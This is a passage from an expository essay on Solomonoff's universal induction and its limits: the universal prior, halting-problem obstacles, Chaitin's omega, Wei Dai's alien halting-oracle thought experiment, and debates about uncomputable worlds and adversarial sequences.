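# Questions universal induction cannot represent: uncomputable worlds, self-location and embeddedness

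## How universal induction predicts, and what it counts as a hypothesis

Universal induction is a mathematical method for predicting what comes next in a stream of data. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and many writers call it Solomonoff induction. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines what those programs would print next into a single prediction. No real machine can carry it out in full. People study it as an idealized model of how a predictor with unlimited computing power might learn about the world from scratch.

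Critics have found worlds and questions that universal induction seems unable to handle. It gives no weight to worlds that no computer could simulate. It has no obvious way to represent questions about where or when in the world the predictor is. It also treats the predictor as being outside the world and observing a sequence of symbols. How serious each complaint is depends on details of how universal induction works, so this section explains those first.

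### Programs as hypotheses

Universal induction takes its data as a string of bits and assigns a probability to the next bit. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that almost any problem of learning from experience, including classification and regression, can be put in this form. Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, imagines the string as everything a person has ever sensed, or everything a robot's webcam has recorded, at roughly four billion bits a second. Predicting whether Canada will invade the United States then means assigning probabilities to the future pixels that would spell out a headline about the invasion.

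In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a program for a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The machine runs the program and prints a string of bits, which may be infinite. The program is kept if its output begins with the bits observed so far and rejected otherwise. A program may simulate an entire physical universe to produce its output, but only the printed bits count as a prediction.

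A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^-n, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024 and an 11-bit program has half that. Rathmanner and Hutter picture the universal machine reading random input, with each bit set by a coin flip. A program's weight is then the chance that the flips produce that program.

The weights must have a finite sum, but they don't if every binary string counts as a program. The sceptical character in Yudkowsky's dialogue notices that the programs "0", "1" and "01" alone would weigh 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4, which is more than one. The usual solution is to require that no valid program be the beginning of another, so if "0" is a program, "01" cannot be. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves that this is enough. If each program is read as the opening binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, a program of length n corresponds to an interval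 of width 2^−n, which is also its weight. The intervals don't overlap, because no program begins another, and they all fit between 0 and 1, so their widths cannot sum to more than 1.

The probability of a string x is now a sum over programs:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that p would no longer print x if its last bit were removed. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines the probability that the symbol a follows x as M(xa)/M(x), the ratio of two such sums. The denominator adds up the weights of the programs that fit the data so far, and the numerator includes only those that also print a next. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. Programs that contradict the data drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights.

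The universal prior is the set of weights before any data arrive. The universal predictor is the ideal reasoner that starts from those weights. The predictor's hypothesis class is the set of possible data sources it gives positive weight.

### Three programs and two bits

Suppose that the machine had only three programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 4/16 | 1111… |
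| B | 3 bits | 2/16 | 1010… |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1000… |

The total weight is 7/16. All three programs print 1 first, so the mixture predicts 1 with certainty, and seeing a 1 doesn't change the programs' relative weights. For the second bit, the programs that print 11 weigh 4/16 and those that print 10 weigh 3/16. Dividing by 7/16 gives a probability of 4/7 for another 1 and 3/7 for a 0.

The next bit is 0, which permanently rules out program A, the simplest program and so the one with the most weight. B and C both predicted the two bits seen so far, so their weights differ only because their lengths do. B is one bit shorter than C and has twice the weight, so the mixture now gives probability 2/3 to B's prediction that the third bit is 1 and 1/3 to C's prediction that it is 0.

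### Hypotheses that contain chance

Programs like these are deterministic, while much of the world looks random. One remedy is to let a hypothesis be a program that outputs probabilities. Yudkowsky compares three such hypotheses about a barrel of green and white balls, after a draw of one green and then one white. The hypothesis that the proportion is unknown, with every proportion equally likely, gives this pair a probability of 1/6. The hypothesis that the barrel holds ten balls of each colour gives it about 1/4. The hypothesis that the colours alternate gives it 1/2, if either colour is equally likely to come first. If the prior odds were 3:2:1 in favour of the simpler rules, the three hypotheses would be almost equally probable after these two draws. If the example is extended to a third draw, the first two hypotheses give green a probability of 1/2, the alternating rule gives it 1, and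 the weighted average of the three is about 2/3.

The other remedy is to change nothing, because the deterministic programs already cover chance. The character who defends the method in Yudkowsky's dialogue admits that he can't quite see why. They cover it because the machine's input is random. Take a 12-bit program that tells the machine to copy all further input straight to its output. For any string of n bits, exactly one n-bit continuation of the input makes the machine print it, so the program adds 2^−(12+n) to the string's probability, which is 2^−12 times the probability a fair coin would give. Each run is deterministic, but together the runs act as a fair-coin hypothesis with weight 2^−12. Rathmanner and Hutter state the general result that the sum over deterministic programs and a mixture over a very wide class of random sources agree up to a multiplicative constant. Sunehag and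 Hutter cite a later proof that the constant can be removed, so the two descriptions define exactly the same objects.

### Lost probability and the halting problem

If program C in the toy mixture is changed to print 1, then 0, and then run forever without printing anything more, the surviving weight after the data "10" is still 3/16. Of that, 2/16 predicts that the next bit is 1, and none predicts 0. Dividing by 3/16 gives a probability of 2/3 for 1 and 0 for 0, and the remaining 1/3 belongs to no outcome. A probability assignment whose total may fall short of one is called a semimeasure. It satisfies M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x), whereas a probability measure requires equality. Some authors interpret the missing probability as the chance that the predictor dies. In the critical survey *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) finds no such interpretation convincing and treats the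 shortfall as a drawback accepted for formal reasons.

We can't simply remove the silent programs, because there is no general way to identify them. The halting problem is to decide, for every program, whether it ever stops, and no program solves it. If a program H always answered correctly, we could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When given its own text, D stops exactly if it does not stop, so H cannot exist.

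The same obstacle prevents any direct calculation of M. For any program q, there is a program that prints 1 and 0, then runs q without printing anything, and prints another 1 only if q stops. Knowing whether this program counts towards M(101) requires knowing whether q stops. Indirect methods fail too, since no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence, as Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. Here, "computable" means that some fixed program can calculate the result in finite time, to any requested accuracy.

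An algorithm can still approximate M(x) by running every program in parallel, a step at a time, and adding a program's weight to a tally when it prints x. The tally climbs towards M(x) and never overshoots, but we can never tell how far it has left to go, because a short program that has printed nothing yet may still print x. Predictions are harder to approximate. Each is estimated as a ratio of two such tallies, which climb at different times, so the estimate can move away from the right answer before it comes back. Sterkenburg gives a proof that no algorithm can even approach the predictions steadily from below, so the estimates are only guaranteed to converge in the limit.

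### Why no rival can win by much

The method's main guarantee needs two definitions. One distribution dominates another if it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability the other does. Log loss is the penalty for a prediction, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A predictor that gave probability 1/2 to the symbol that came next loses 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/8 loses 3 bits.

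A mixture dominates each of its members for an almost trivial reason. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and if a predictor ν has weight w in the mixture, one of the terms is w·ν(x). So M(x) ≥ w·ν(x). Probabilities of successive bits multiply, which means that losses add, and the total loss on the string x is −log M(x). Then, in one line,

−log M(x) ≤ −log (w·ν(x)) = −log ν(x) − log w.

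The loss of the mixture exceeds the loss of ν by at most −log w, where w is the weight of ν in the mixture. This bound holds for any sequence, however the data arose and however long it runs. For example, if ν has a weight of 2^−20, it can beat the mixture by at most 20 bits in total.

The toy mixture illustrates the bound. If the true sequence is 101010…, program B, which holds 2 of the 7 units of weight, predicts it perfectly. The mixture loses nothing on the first bit, log(7/3) ≈ 1.22 bits on the second and log(3/2) ≈ 0.58 on the third. After that, only B still matches the sequence, so there are no further losses. The total loss is log(7/2) = −log(2/7) ≈ 1.81 bits.

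Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a human infant, whose inborn wiring he supposes to be a program of 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits. The infant starts with a great deal of useful knowledge about the world that the universal predictor lacks. Each time the predictor gives the next pixel half the probability that the infant gives it, it loses one bit relative to the infant, and it can lose at most 600 million bits in total. That limit is small compared with the amount of data, since his imaginary webcam delivers as many bits in about a sixth of a second.

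All these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Moving to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translating program, but that number can be arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, some universal machine has a one-bit program for it. They reply that such a machine is unnatural, but admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". Yudkowsky uses an example to argue that the effect is limited. Suppose a machine is rigged so that the rule "the next bit is 1 with probability 99 per cent" takes one bit to write down, while a sensible rule for learning frequencies takes 200. On data that are half ones and half zeros, the rigged rule loses about two bits more per observation than the sensible one, so its initial advantage is gone after roughly a hundred observations. For the advantage to last longer, the machine would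 have to make every reasonable alternative enormously long. This argument seems right, but the constant can still dominate predictions on a finite stretch of data, and finite data are all anyone has.

### Reliability and optimality

Sterkenburg distinguishes two accounts of what the method has achieved, and most of the later disputes depend on which one a defender has in mind.

If the source of the data is computable, meaning that some program can work out its probabilities, then with probability one the universal predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on the total error for a deterministic sequence whose shortest program is K bits long. At each step, the error is the amount by which the probability assigned to the correct bit falls short of 1. Summed over the whole infinite sequence, these errors come to at most about 0.69 times K. If the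 shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 693, so the errors must approach zero. For random sources, a similar bound holds for the total expected squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities.

All of that is conditional, and anyone who relies on it assumes that nature produces only computable patterns. Sterkenburg calls this an inductive assumption like any other, and one that is hard to evaluate.

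Optimality means that on any sequence, the predictor's log loss is nearly as low as that of every competitor in its class. This bound assumes nothing about nature. The idea is that data may come from any source, but any prediction method people can build must be computable. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's attempt to justify induction, which granted that induction might fail but argued that it succeeds wherever any method could. If the world were uncomputable, the premise of reliability would fail, but the predictor would still be optimal against computable rivals.

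Optimality bounds the predictor's total extra loss, but it does not guarantee that the predictor will converge on every sequence where some rival does. Sterkenburg notes that even two universal predictors built on different machines can fail to agree in the long run on some sequences.

The universal predictor is not computable, so it is not a possible method if only computable methods count. Leonid Levin's rigorous version of the theory, from around 1970, widens the class to semimeasures that some program can approximate from below. This class includes M, but the predictions derived from M still do not meet the same standard of computability. Sterkenburg concludes that the definition exceeds one requirement and falls short of the other. He adds that anyone who has given up on a computable predictor might as well use a plain mixture over all computable probability measures, which is simpler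 and loses no probability.

### Random is not the same as uncomputable

Universal induction can handle the flips of a fair coin, even though a coin flipped forever almost certainly produces an uncomputable sequence. There are only countably many programs, so they can print only countably many infinite sequences, and a fair coin has probability zero of producing any of them. Nobody can predict the individual flips, but universal induction only needs the source's probabilities to be computable, and these are one half on every flip. The copying program described above gives the coin a weight of 2^−12, so the universal predictor will lose at most 12 bits more than someone who knew from the start that the coin was fair.

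A coin whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number, as most real numbers are, is a harder case. No program states the true probabilities exactly. But Laplace's rule of succession, a very short program that estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), converges on the true chance whatever it is, and the universal predictor M never does much worse than Laplace's rule. Rathmanner and Hutter show more generally that M does well in any uncomputable environment where some computable predictor does well.

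The troublesome source involves no chance. It is the sequence whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program in an ordered list of all programs eventually stops, and 0 if it does not. Every digit has a definite value, but no program prints the sequence, since such a program would solve the halting problem. The only hypothesis that predicts every digit correctly with certainty is "it is this sequence", and no program represents that hypothesis and could be given its weight, so the reliability theorem does not apply.

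### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends universal induction from prediction to action. It is an ideal agent that acts to maximise reward under a version of the universal prior. Its hypotheses are environments, which Sunehag and Hutter describe as programs that take in the agent's actions and return perceptions, each consisting of an observation and a reward. Each environment gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of its shortest description. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. The agent discards environments that conflict with its history, calculates the weighted average of the total reward each policy would bring across the rest, and follows the policy with the highest average. AIXI inherits the predictor's uncomputability and its separation from the environment, with agent and environment exchanging only actions and perceptions.

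### What defenders claim

No one can run universal induction, so it is usually defended as a standard. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" for inductive systems. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess, which no computer can calculate but practical programs approximate. Yudkowsky argues that Solomonoff did for learning what Claude Shannon did for chess. Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no automaton could ever play the game, but in 1950 Shannon wrote down a procedure that would play it perfectly given enough computing power. Good chess machines were still decades away, but in Yudkowsky's view the confusion about what such a machine would have to do was over. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue, gjm, objects that Solomonoff's step was smaller, because his procedure needs an infinite amount of computation and Shannon's needs only a finite amount. Sterkenburg raises a more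 serious objection: every computable approximation loses the universality that made the ideal attractive, and with a suitable choice of machine, any prediction method counts as an approximation to it.

Defenders also say the theory vindicates Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter find it striking that a preference for short programs follows from treating all long input strings alike. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the theory's guarantees. They follow from dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight. Replacing the coin flips with other computable random inputs also produces the same family of predictors, but shorter programs are then not necessarily more probable. Sterkenburg has the stronger argument, at least about what the theorems prove.

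According to Rathmanner and Hutter, the hypothesis class of computable sources includes "essentially any conceivable natural environment", so a scientist using the method would never meet a reasonable new theory that the prior left out. They add that including uncomputable environments would not change any prediction, because each would have a universal prior of zero.

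## An alien black box that claims to solve the halting problem

In July 2005 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described a theory that the universal prior leaves out but that scientists might still come to believe. He presented it in a short science-fiction story, *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005), posted to a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. In the story, aliens contact Earth and report that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They also claim to make halting oracles, devices that correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. Each oracle is a sealed black box that takes one query an hour. The aliens hand over a sample and offer to sell more at a reasonable price, but nobody may open a box to see how it works.

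Earth's best scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it, and many people are ready to buy. The AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale because its designers gave it the universal prior. It announces that halting oracles have zero probability, so the sample must have answered every query correctly by chance.

The AI in the story follows a view that Hal Finney (2005) had proposed on the same list three days earlier, in *UD + ASSA*. Finney took the universal prior as an account of what exists and added an assumption about which observer one should expect to be, but the story depends only on the prior.

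Dai concludes that people do not reason like this AI. Most of us doubt that halting oracles exist, but some evidence would convince us, so universal induction fails to capture part of what we mean by learning from experience. Two years later, in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) warned that programmers might build the prior into a real AI, which would then reject uncomputable phenomena no matter what it observed.

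The AI claims that an oracle has zero probability and that the box has been lucky. The first claim is true in a sense. The second doesn't follow from it, and a calculation shows that it is false.

### What has probability zero

Suppose the scientists list all programs in an order that a computer could generate, such as shortest first and alphabetically within each length. They feed the programs to the box in that order and write down 1 when it outputs "halts" and 0 when it outputs "never halts".

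If the box is right about every program, these digits form the halting sequence, which no program prints and no hypothesis in the class predicts with certainty. The predictor's probability for the first n correct answers shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the AI is justified in assigning probability zero only to the whole infinite sequence.

The scientists only ever see finitely many answers. Any finite string of answers has a program that prints it, even if the program just contains a copy of the string, so any finite run of correct answers has a positive probability, however long it is. Moshe Looks, a colleague of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, raised this objection within hours of Dai's post. He argued that the AI would surely give some probability to a machine that solved the halting problem for programs up to some enormous size, and that such a machine would be his own best guess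 about the box. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how small that probability is.

### A million answers in a few dozen bits

A million yes-or-no answers with no pattern take a million bits to write down. The answers to halting questions have a lot of pattern, although no computer can use it efficiently.

If we know that exactly three of eight programs halt, we can find out which three by running all eight in parallel, one step each at a time, until three have stopped. If those are the second, third and seventh, the other five will never stop, and the answers are 01100010. We don't have to prove that any program runs forever. The number of programs and the number that halt are enough to recover the whole string.

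The same procedure works for n programs. The number that halt is between 0 and n, so it takes about log₂ n bits to write, which is 20 bits for a million programs. Writing n takes another 20, and about a dozen more are enough to mark where the numbers begin and end. The instructions for listing the programs and running them in parallel have a length that doesn't depend on n. A program of roughly fifty bits plus a constant therefore prints all million answers.

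This is a case of Barzdins's lemma, published in 1968. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states it for any set whose members a program can list, such as the set of programs that halt. Given n, the yes-or-no answers about membership for the first n candidates can be described in at most log n + c bits, where c is a constant for that set. If the description must also supply n, the usual bound is 2 log n plus a constant. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* (Kummer, 1994) proves that this bound is the best possible for such sets in general.

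If an L-bit program prints the answers, the universal predictor's total log loss on them is at most L bits. On a million answers, it loses about fifty bits plus a constant, while a predictor that gives every answer a probability of one half loses a million bits. The universal predictor loses more than one bit each time it gives the correct answer a probability below one half, so this can happen only about fifty times, plus the constant, in a million queries, which would take 114 years at one query an hour.

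The mixture contains a program for each possible value of the count. A program whose count is too low stops waiting too soon and lists some slow program as never halting. The predictor discards this hypothesis when the box answers that the slow program halts. A program whose count is too high waits forever for another program to halt, so it prints nothing and never contributes to a prediction. Its weight is part of the lost probability that makes the universal prior a semimeasure.

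The universal predictor comes to give nearly all the correct answers a high probability, and its loss per answer shrinks towards zero. A predictor that attributed the box's successes to chance would keep giving each new answer a probability of one half.

No practical machine could copy this performance. The parallel run may take longer than any limit that a computer could work out in advance, and the universal predictor ignores running time. The second half of Barzdins's lemma, as Daylight and colleagues report it, covers the case where running time is limited. There is a listable set for which, under any computable time limit, a description of the first n answers needs at least a fixed fraction of n bits. The fraction depends on the time limit and may be tiny, but the description now grows in proportion to n. The scientists in the story must also finish their calculations, so they cannot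 use the shorter description either.

### Chaitin's omega

Dai replied to Looks the next day. He argued that the AI would assign a probability of about 2^−S to the box being able to solve the halting problem for all programs up to S bits long, while a human would assign a much higher probability. As S grows, the AI's probability tends to zero and the human's levels off at a positive value.

The estimate comes from omega, a number that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined. Omega is the probability that a universal machine eventually halts when its input is a sequence of coin flips. It equals the sum of 2^−length over all the programs that halt.

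The first S binary digits of omega are enough to work out which programs of up to S bits halt. Suppose the first three digits are 101, so that omega lies between 5/8 and 6/8. We run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each one that halts to a tally. The tally climbs towards omega, so it eventually reaches 5/8. After that, no other program of three bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 1/8 and push the tally to 6/8 or more, which is above omega.

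Omega's digits are precisely defined, but they look random and cannot be compressed. The shortest program for the first S of them is about S bits long, up to a constant, so the universal predictor beats a coin-guesser on them by at most a fixed number of bits.

A string of halting answers is highly compressible and omega is not, even though each can be computed from the other, because omega holds the same information much more densely. No program may be the beginning of another, so there are at most 2^S programs of up to S bits. For S = 20, that is at most about a million programs, and the first 20 binary digits of omega are enough to work out all their answers. Dai's 2^−S and the logarithm in Barzdins's lemma therefore express the same fact. Assigning a probability of 2^−20 to a list of answers means losing 20 bits over the whole list, whereas guessing by coin flips would give a list of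 a million answers a probability of 2^−1,000,000.

Dai also puts his point in a form that doesn't depend on the starting probabilities. Suppose tests have shown that the box is right about all programs up to size S. However large S is, the AI assigns a probability of only 2^−100 to the box being right about all programs up to size S + 100. The AI can still trust the box's individual answers, because the list of new answers can contain nearly 2^(S+100) entries, and a loss of 100 bits over that many answers leaves almost every one with a probability very close to 1.

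### The digits on a sheet of paper

In a later version of the story, compression no longer helps the predictor. Instead of a box, the aliens hand over a sheet of paper with a thousand binary digits, which they say are the first thousand digits of omega. Scientists soon confirm the first few, then a few more over the next couple of generations, at a decreasing rate.

Each digit that proved correct would make people more confident in the whole sheet. According to the objection, the universal predictor would still give the next digit a probability of one half, however many earlier ones had matched, because omega's digits look random to it.

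The objection leaves out that the predictor has already observed the sheet, so its data contain all thousand printed digits before the scientists confirm any of them. The predictor incurs a loss of about a thousand bits when it first reads the digits, which the human readers couldn't have predicted either. But when the scientists later compute a digit, the result repeats one already in the data. The rule "the digit we compute matches the digit on the paper" is a short program that looks up the earlier digit and repeats it, without computing omega.

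Suppose the program for copying is 20 bits longer than the program that treats the scientists' results as coin flips. The copying program then starts at odds of about a million to one against. Each match doubles its odds, because the copying program gives the result a probability of 1 and the coin-flip program gives it one half. After 20 matches the two programs are equally probable, and after 30 the odds favor copying by about a thousand to one.

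The scientists might never confirm as many as 20 digits, and then the predictor's starting weights would matter a great deal. But if the predictor also has data on the rest of human life, that data includes countless cases where someone writes down a figure and someone else later works out the same one. Given those cases, the rule that a calculation agrees with a printed answer needs far fewer than 20 extra bits.

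The same point holds in an example without scientists. Two orbs in space each send out the digits of omega, and the second always sends a digit just after the first. Nobody can predict the first orb, and neither can universal induction. But after a few pairs the universal predictor learns that the second orb repeats the first, and from then on it loses about one bit per pair instead of two. It doesn't treat the agreement as a coincidence, even though it has no hypothesis on which both orbs send omega, because "repeat the last digit" is a computable rule for predicting the second orb and dominance ensures that the predictor learns it. The universal predictor can use one uncomputable part of the world to predict another if the connection between them is computable.

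The black box works in the same way if someone checks its answers. As the scientists see programs halt after the box outputs that they will, the predictor learns to expect this match. In this sense, it learns to trust the box.

A universal inductor can trust the box and still give a probability of only 2^−100 to the correct answers for the next range of programs. It trusts the box in the sense that it gives a high probability to later checks agreeing with whatever the box says. The 2^−100 is the probability of one particular long list of answers, which happens to be the correct one. Similarly, a gambler holding two sealed copies of a lottery result can be sure that they agree while giving any particular result a minute chance.

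This weakens Dai's comparison, because the human's steady confidence is also confidence that the box is right, whatever the right answers are. No human could list those answers in advance. But a person still has a notion of a right answer that applies even if no one ever checks it, while the predictor has only the later observations.

### How anyone could test the box

The logician Harvey Friedman asked how to test such a device more than a year before Dai's post. In Friedman (2004), *Crystal Ball Theory*, "Hyperaliens" have left a sealed crystal ball with a keyboard in the Nevada desert. It accepts any Turing machine (a simple kind of program) with at most 100 instructions and displays whether the machine halts. The makers guarantee the first 1,000 answers. Davis (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, observed that the size limit removes the usual conceptual objections to such devices.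 There are only finitely many machines within the limit, so a finite table could contain every answer.

If the box says "halts", we can check the answer by running the program until it stops, although the wait may be hopelessly long. If it says "never halts", running the program can't confirm the answer, but if the program stops, that proves the box is not an oracle. A message in an earlier exchange, *Church-Turing hypothesis*, contains the claim that nobody could either confirm or falsify a device's power to solve the halting problem, but the part about falsification is too strong.

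Testers can also turn the box's claim that a program p halts into a claim about when p halts. They write a second program that runs p for t steps, halts if p has stopped by then, and otherwise loops forever. They ask the box about this second program for t = 2, 4, 8 and so on, then narrow the range to find the exact step at which p is supposed to stop. If that number is small enough, they run p for that many steps to check whether it stops then.

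A similar method can make some "never halts" answers checkable. The testers write a program that searches for the first proof that p runs forever, and halts only if the ith bit of that proof is 1. They ask the box whether this program halts for each i in turn, and the answers give the bits of a proof, which any computer can verify quickly. At one query an hour, a proof of 10,000 bits would take nearly fourteen months.

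This works only where a proof exists. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson reports a result with Adam Yedidia. It implies that, if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, some machine with 8,000 states runs forever but those axioms can't prove that it does. If the box outputs "never halts" for such a machine, it can't support the answer with a proof from those axioms. Every fixed set of axioms has such cases among sufficiently long programs.

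A box could also succeed in the checkable cases without solving the halting problem. In *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, Finney (2005) supposed that the aliens had found a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, though most computer scientists doubt that such a method can exist. A box using it would pass any test in which humans set a hard problem and verified the solution. Finney found this easier to believe than a real oracle. Dai suggested choosing a solution at random and building a hard test problem around it. For example, a travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, could be made so that the shortest route is known in advance. Finney doubted that such problems would still be hard. He added that a box which solved every problem anyone gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

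Finney's doubt applies to more than one kind of fake. A fake needs to be right only about the queries that someone will check. To check an answer, the scientists need some method of finding or verifying it, and the aliens could have the same method and a faster computer.

The size and speed of the box limit how it could be faked. A table of answers for all programs of up to 100 bits might need 2^100 entries. If each entry took up one carbon atom, the table would weigh about 25 tonnes, too much for a box that people could keep at home. The table could be compressed into 100 digits of omega, but then the box would need an enormous amount of time to recover the answers. Bruno Marchal, another member of Dai's mailing list, gave a version of this with 64 digits of omega and 2^64 problems, and argued that even a perfect score would show only that the aliens were very advanced in mathematics. The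 second half of Barzdins's lemma suggests that a computable box can't be small, fast and right about a large enough range of programs all at once. But nobody can establish that the box is right about the whole range, even though its size and speed are easy to observe.

Random queries make cheating harder. In *Crystal Ball Theory/more*, Friedman (2004) answers an objection from the mathematician Timothy Chow, who imagined a second group of aliens. They warn Earth that the Hyperaliens are charlatans who have studied human mathematics and stored the right answer to everything humans can verify. Friedman proposes choosing queries at random and challenging the second group to produce a machine that the crystal ball gets wrong. He also hopes for a proof that any two devices that pass the tests will never disagree. He compares this with the random tests mathematicians use to show that a large number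 is almost certainly prime.

The halting tests are less convincing than tests for primes. A theorem guarantees that if a number is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible random checks will expose it. Nobody has a similar theorem for fake oracles, and a fake could be wrong about only a few very hard programs that a random choice would almost never hit. Also, any test that must end after a fixed time has a finite number of possible questions, so a finite table could hold answers that pass it. Friedman was confident that a rigorous method exists, but he didn't supply one.

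Tests can't rule out every finite device that imitates an oracle. They can only force the rival explanations to become more complex. That may be enough to convince an ordinary reasoner that the box is a real oracle. Suppose she initially gives real oracles a probability of one in a billion, or about 2^−30, and gives a fake that is right about all programs up to S bits a probability of about 2^−S. If she could establish that the box was right about all programs up to 50 bits, a real oracle would be about a million times more probable than a fake that worked only up to that length. These numbers are invented, and establishing that much would be very hard. But the same evidence could never make an oracle the more probable explanation for the universal predictor, because it gives real oracles no prior probability.

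### The missing explanation

Finney thought that someone whose box keeps passing its tests could either keep the theory and treat the box as a trick, or give up the theory. He at first chose to treat it as a trick, because a real oracle would need something infinite inside it, and physicists usually take an infinity in a theory as a sign that the theory is wrong or incomplete. He wrote that for anyone who accepts the universal prior, imagining a real oracle is like imagining a formula that is both true and false. A day later, Finney (2005) softened this in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, accepting that the story is a challenge because nobody should adopt the prior as the foundation of reality without being absolutely certain that oracles can't exist.

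Goertzel thought the problem disappears when we consider what a finite mind can observe. No such mind could observe anything that distinguished "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with the resources I have", so in his view a correct theory of induction should give the two the same probability. The universal prior instead gives the first zero probability and the second a positive probability. Goertzel blamed the prior for this and saw no reason to conclude that induction has no formal theory.

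His premise seems right for black-box tests, but scientists don't rely only on black-box tests. Davis asked whether anyone would accept the crystal ball's output as a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The ball might indicate that a short program searching for a counterexample never halts, which would mean that the conjecture is true. Davis doubted that anyone would accept this as a proof, but he thought it would be different if the aliens explained how the ball worked. A theory of uncomputable physics could predict many other things, such as the outcomes of new experiments, and if those predictions succeeded, scientists could come to believe what the theory implied about the box.

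The universal predictor can use the predictions without adopting the theory. One of its programs might contain the new physics as a set of axioms, derive results about oracles from them, and print what they imply for the next observation. But if a shorter program prints the same bits without mentioning oracles, it gets more weight, and the mixture's forecast does not depend on which program has the true explanation.

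The forecasts differ only on claims that nobody can check. Suppose the box reports that a program searching for a contradiction in set theory will never halt. A scientist who believes the box is an oracle will then be about as sure that set theory is consistent as she is of the box. The universal predictor can expect no contradiction to turn up tomorrow, or in the next thousand years, because the box has been right every time its answers were checked. But it has no hypothesis in which the box is a working oracle and, for that reason, no contradiction will ever turn up.

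The predictor could represent this oracle if it ran its programs on a stronger machine, but Dai pointed out that a stronger box would raise the same problem. The predictor could lose by lacking this belief only if someone can settle a bet about it.

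## Betting on the busy beaver numbers

In the spring of 2009, Dai looked for a bet on which the predictor would lose something. The AI researcher Abram Demski had written that an uncomputable universe is at least conceivable, so a prior described as universal should allow for one. Dai (2009) agreed in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, and Yudkowsky objected. The three argued for three weeks on a small logic mailing list.

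### Yudkowsky's defence

Yudkowsky denied that the universal prior assumes a computable universe. He wrote that its purpose is to match any computable way of assigning probabilities to the universe. A physicist may believe in uncomputable laws, but if her brain is computable, some program makes the same forecasts, and that program has a weight in the mixture. So even if her belief is true, it can give her only a limited advantage over the mixture in log loss. This is a version of the optimality defence.

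Dai accepted that such a person couldn't beat the predictor at forecasting, but he wondered what would happen if she used uncomputable physics to extend her own mind. A commenter on a later post, *Does Solomonoff always win*, gave an example in which the players must forecast the digits of omega. A human with a halting oracle can calculate every digit, while the universal predictor loses about one bit per digit forever. Yudkowsky's claim doesn't cover her, because she is no longer a computable rival once she has the oracle. The commenter also acknowledged that the predictor might do better if the oracle were an ordinary part of its environment.

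Demski had a different reservation. Matching every computable rival doesn't single out Solomonoff's prior, because some uncomputable priors dominate it. His example was a prior proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. No algorithm can approximate that prior even in the limit, and Demski conceded that this might make Solomonoff's the best we can do, in some sense.

### A sequence that always contradicts the predictor

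On 10 June Dai proposed a game in which two players guess whether the next symbol will be 0 or 1 and score a point for each correct guess. The universal predictor guesses whichever symbol it considers more probable, and its rival is a trivial program that always guesses 0. A being with a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that can carry out uncomputable calculations, works out each of the predictor's guesses in advance and makes the next symbol the opposite.

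The predictor never scores. The rival scores whenever the predictor calls 1, which happens infinitely often. If the predictor called only 0 from some point on, the sequence would be all 1s from then on. A short program can print that, so the predictor would learn the pattern and start calling 1. The rival's lead therefore grows without limit.

The learning theorist Tor Lattimore pointed out, in a discussion that Ebtekar (2022) started with *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, that any deterministic guesser can be contradicted in this way. Over any number of rounds, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, while the contradicted guesser is always wrong. In the same discussion, David Dowe traced sequences of this kind back to the philosopher Michael Scriven in 1965. Putnam's argument against computable predictors, in Sterkenburg's form, also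 uses a sequence in which each symbol is one that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence. Dai's sequence is uncomputable because the universal predictor is, so it doesn't conflict with the theorem that the predictor succeeds on computable sources.

Yudkowsky replied that the game uses the wrong scoring rule. The bound on log loss holds for every sequence, including this one. He expected the predictor's probabilities to approach 50 per cent, always slightly on the wrong side, so the predictor would lose only a finite amount more than someone who treated the symbols as coin flips.

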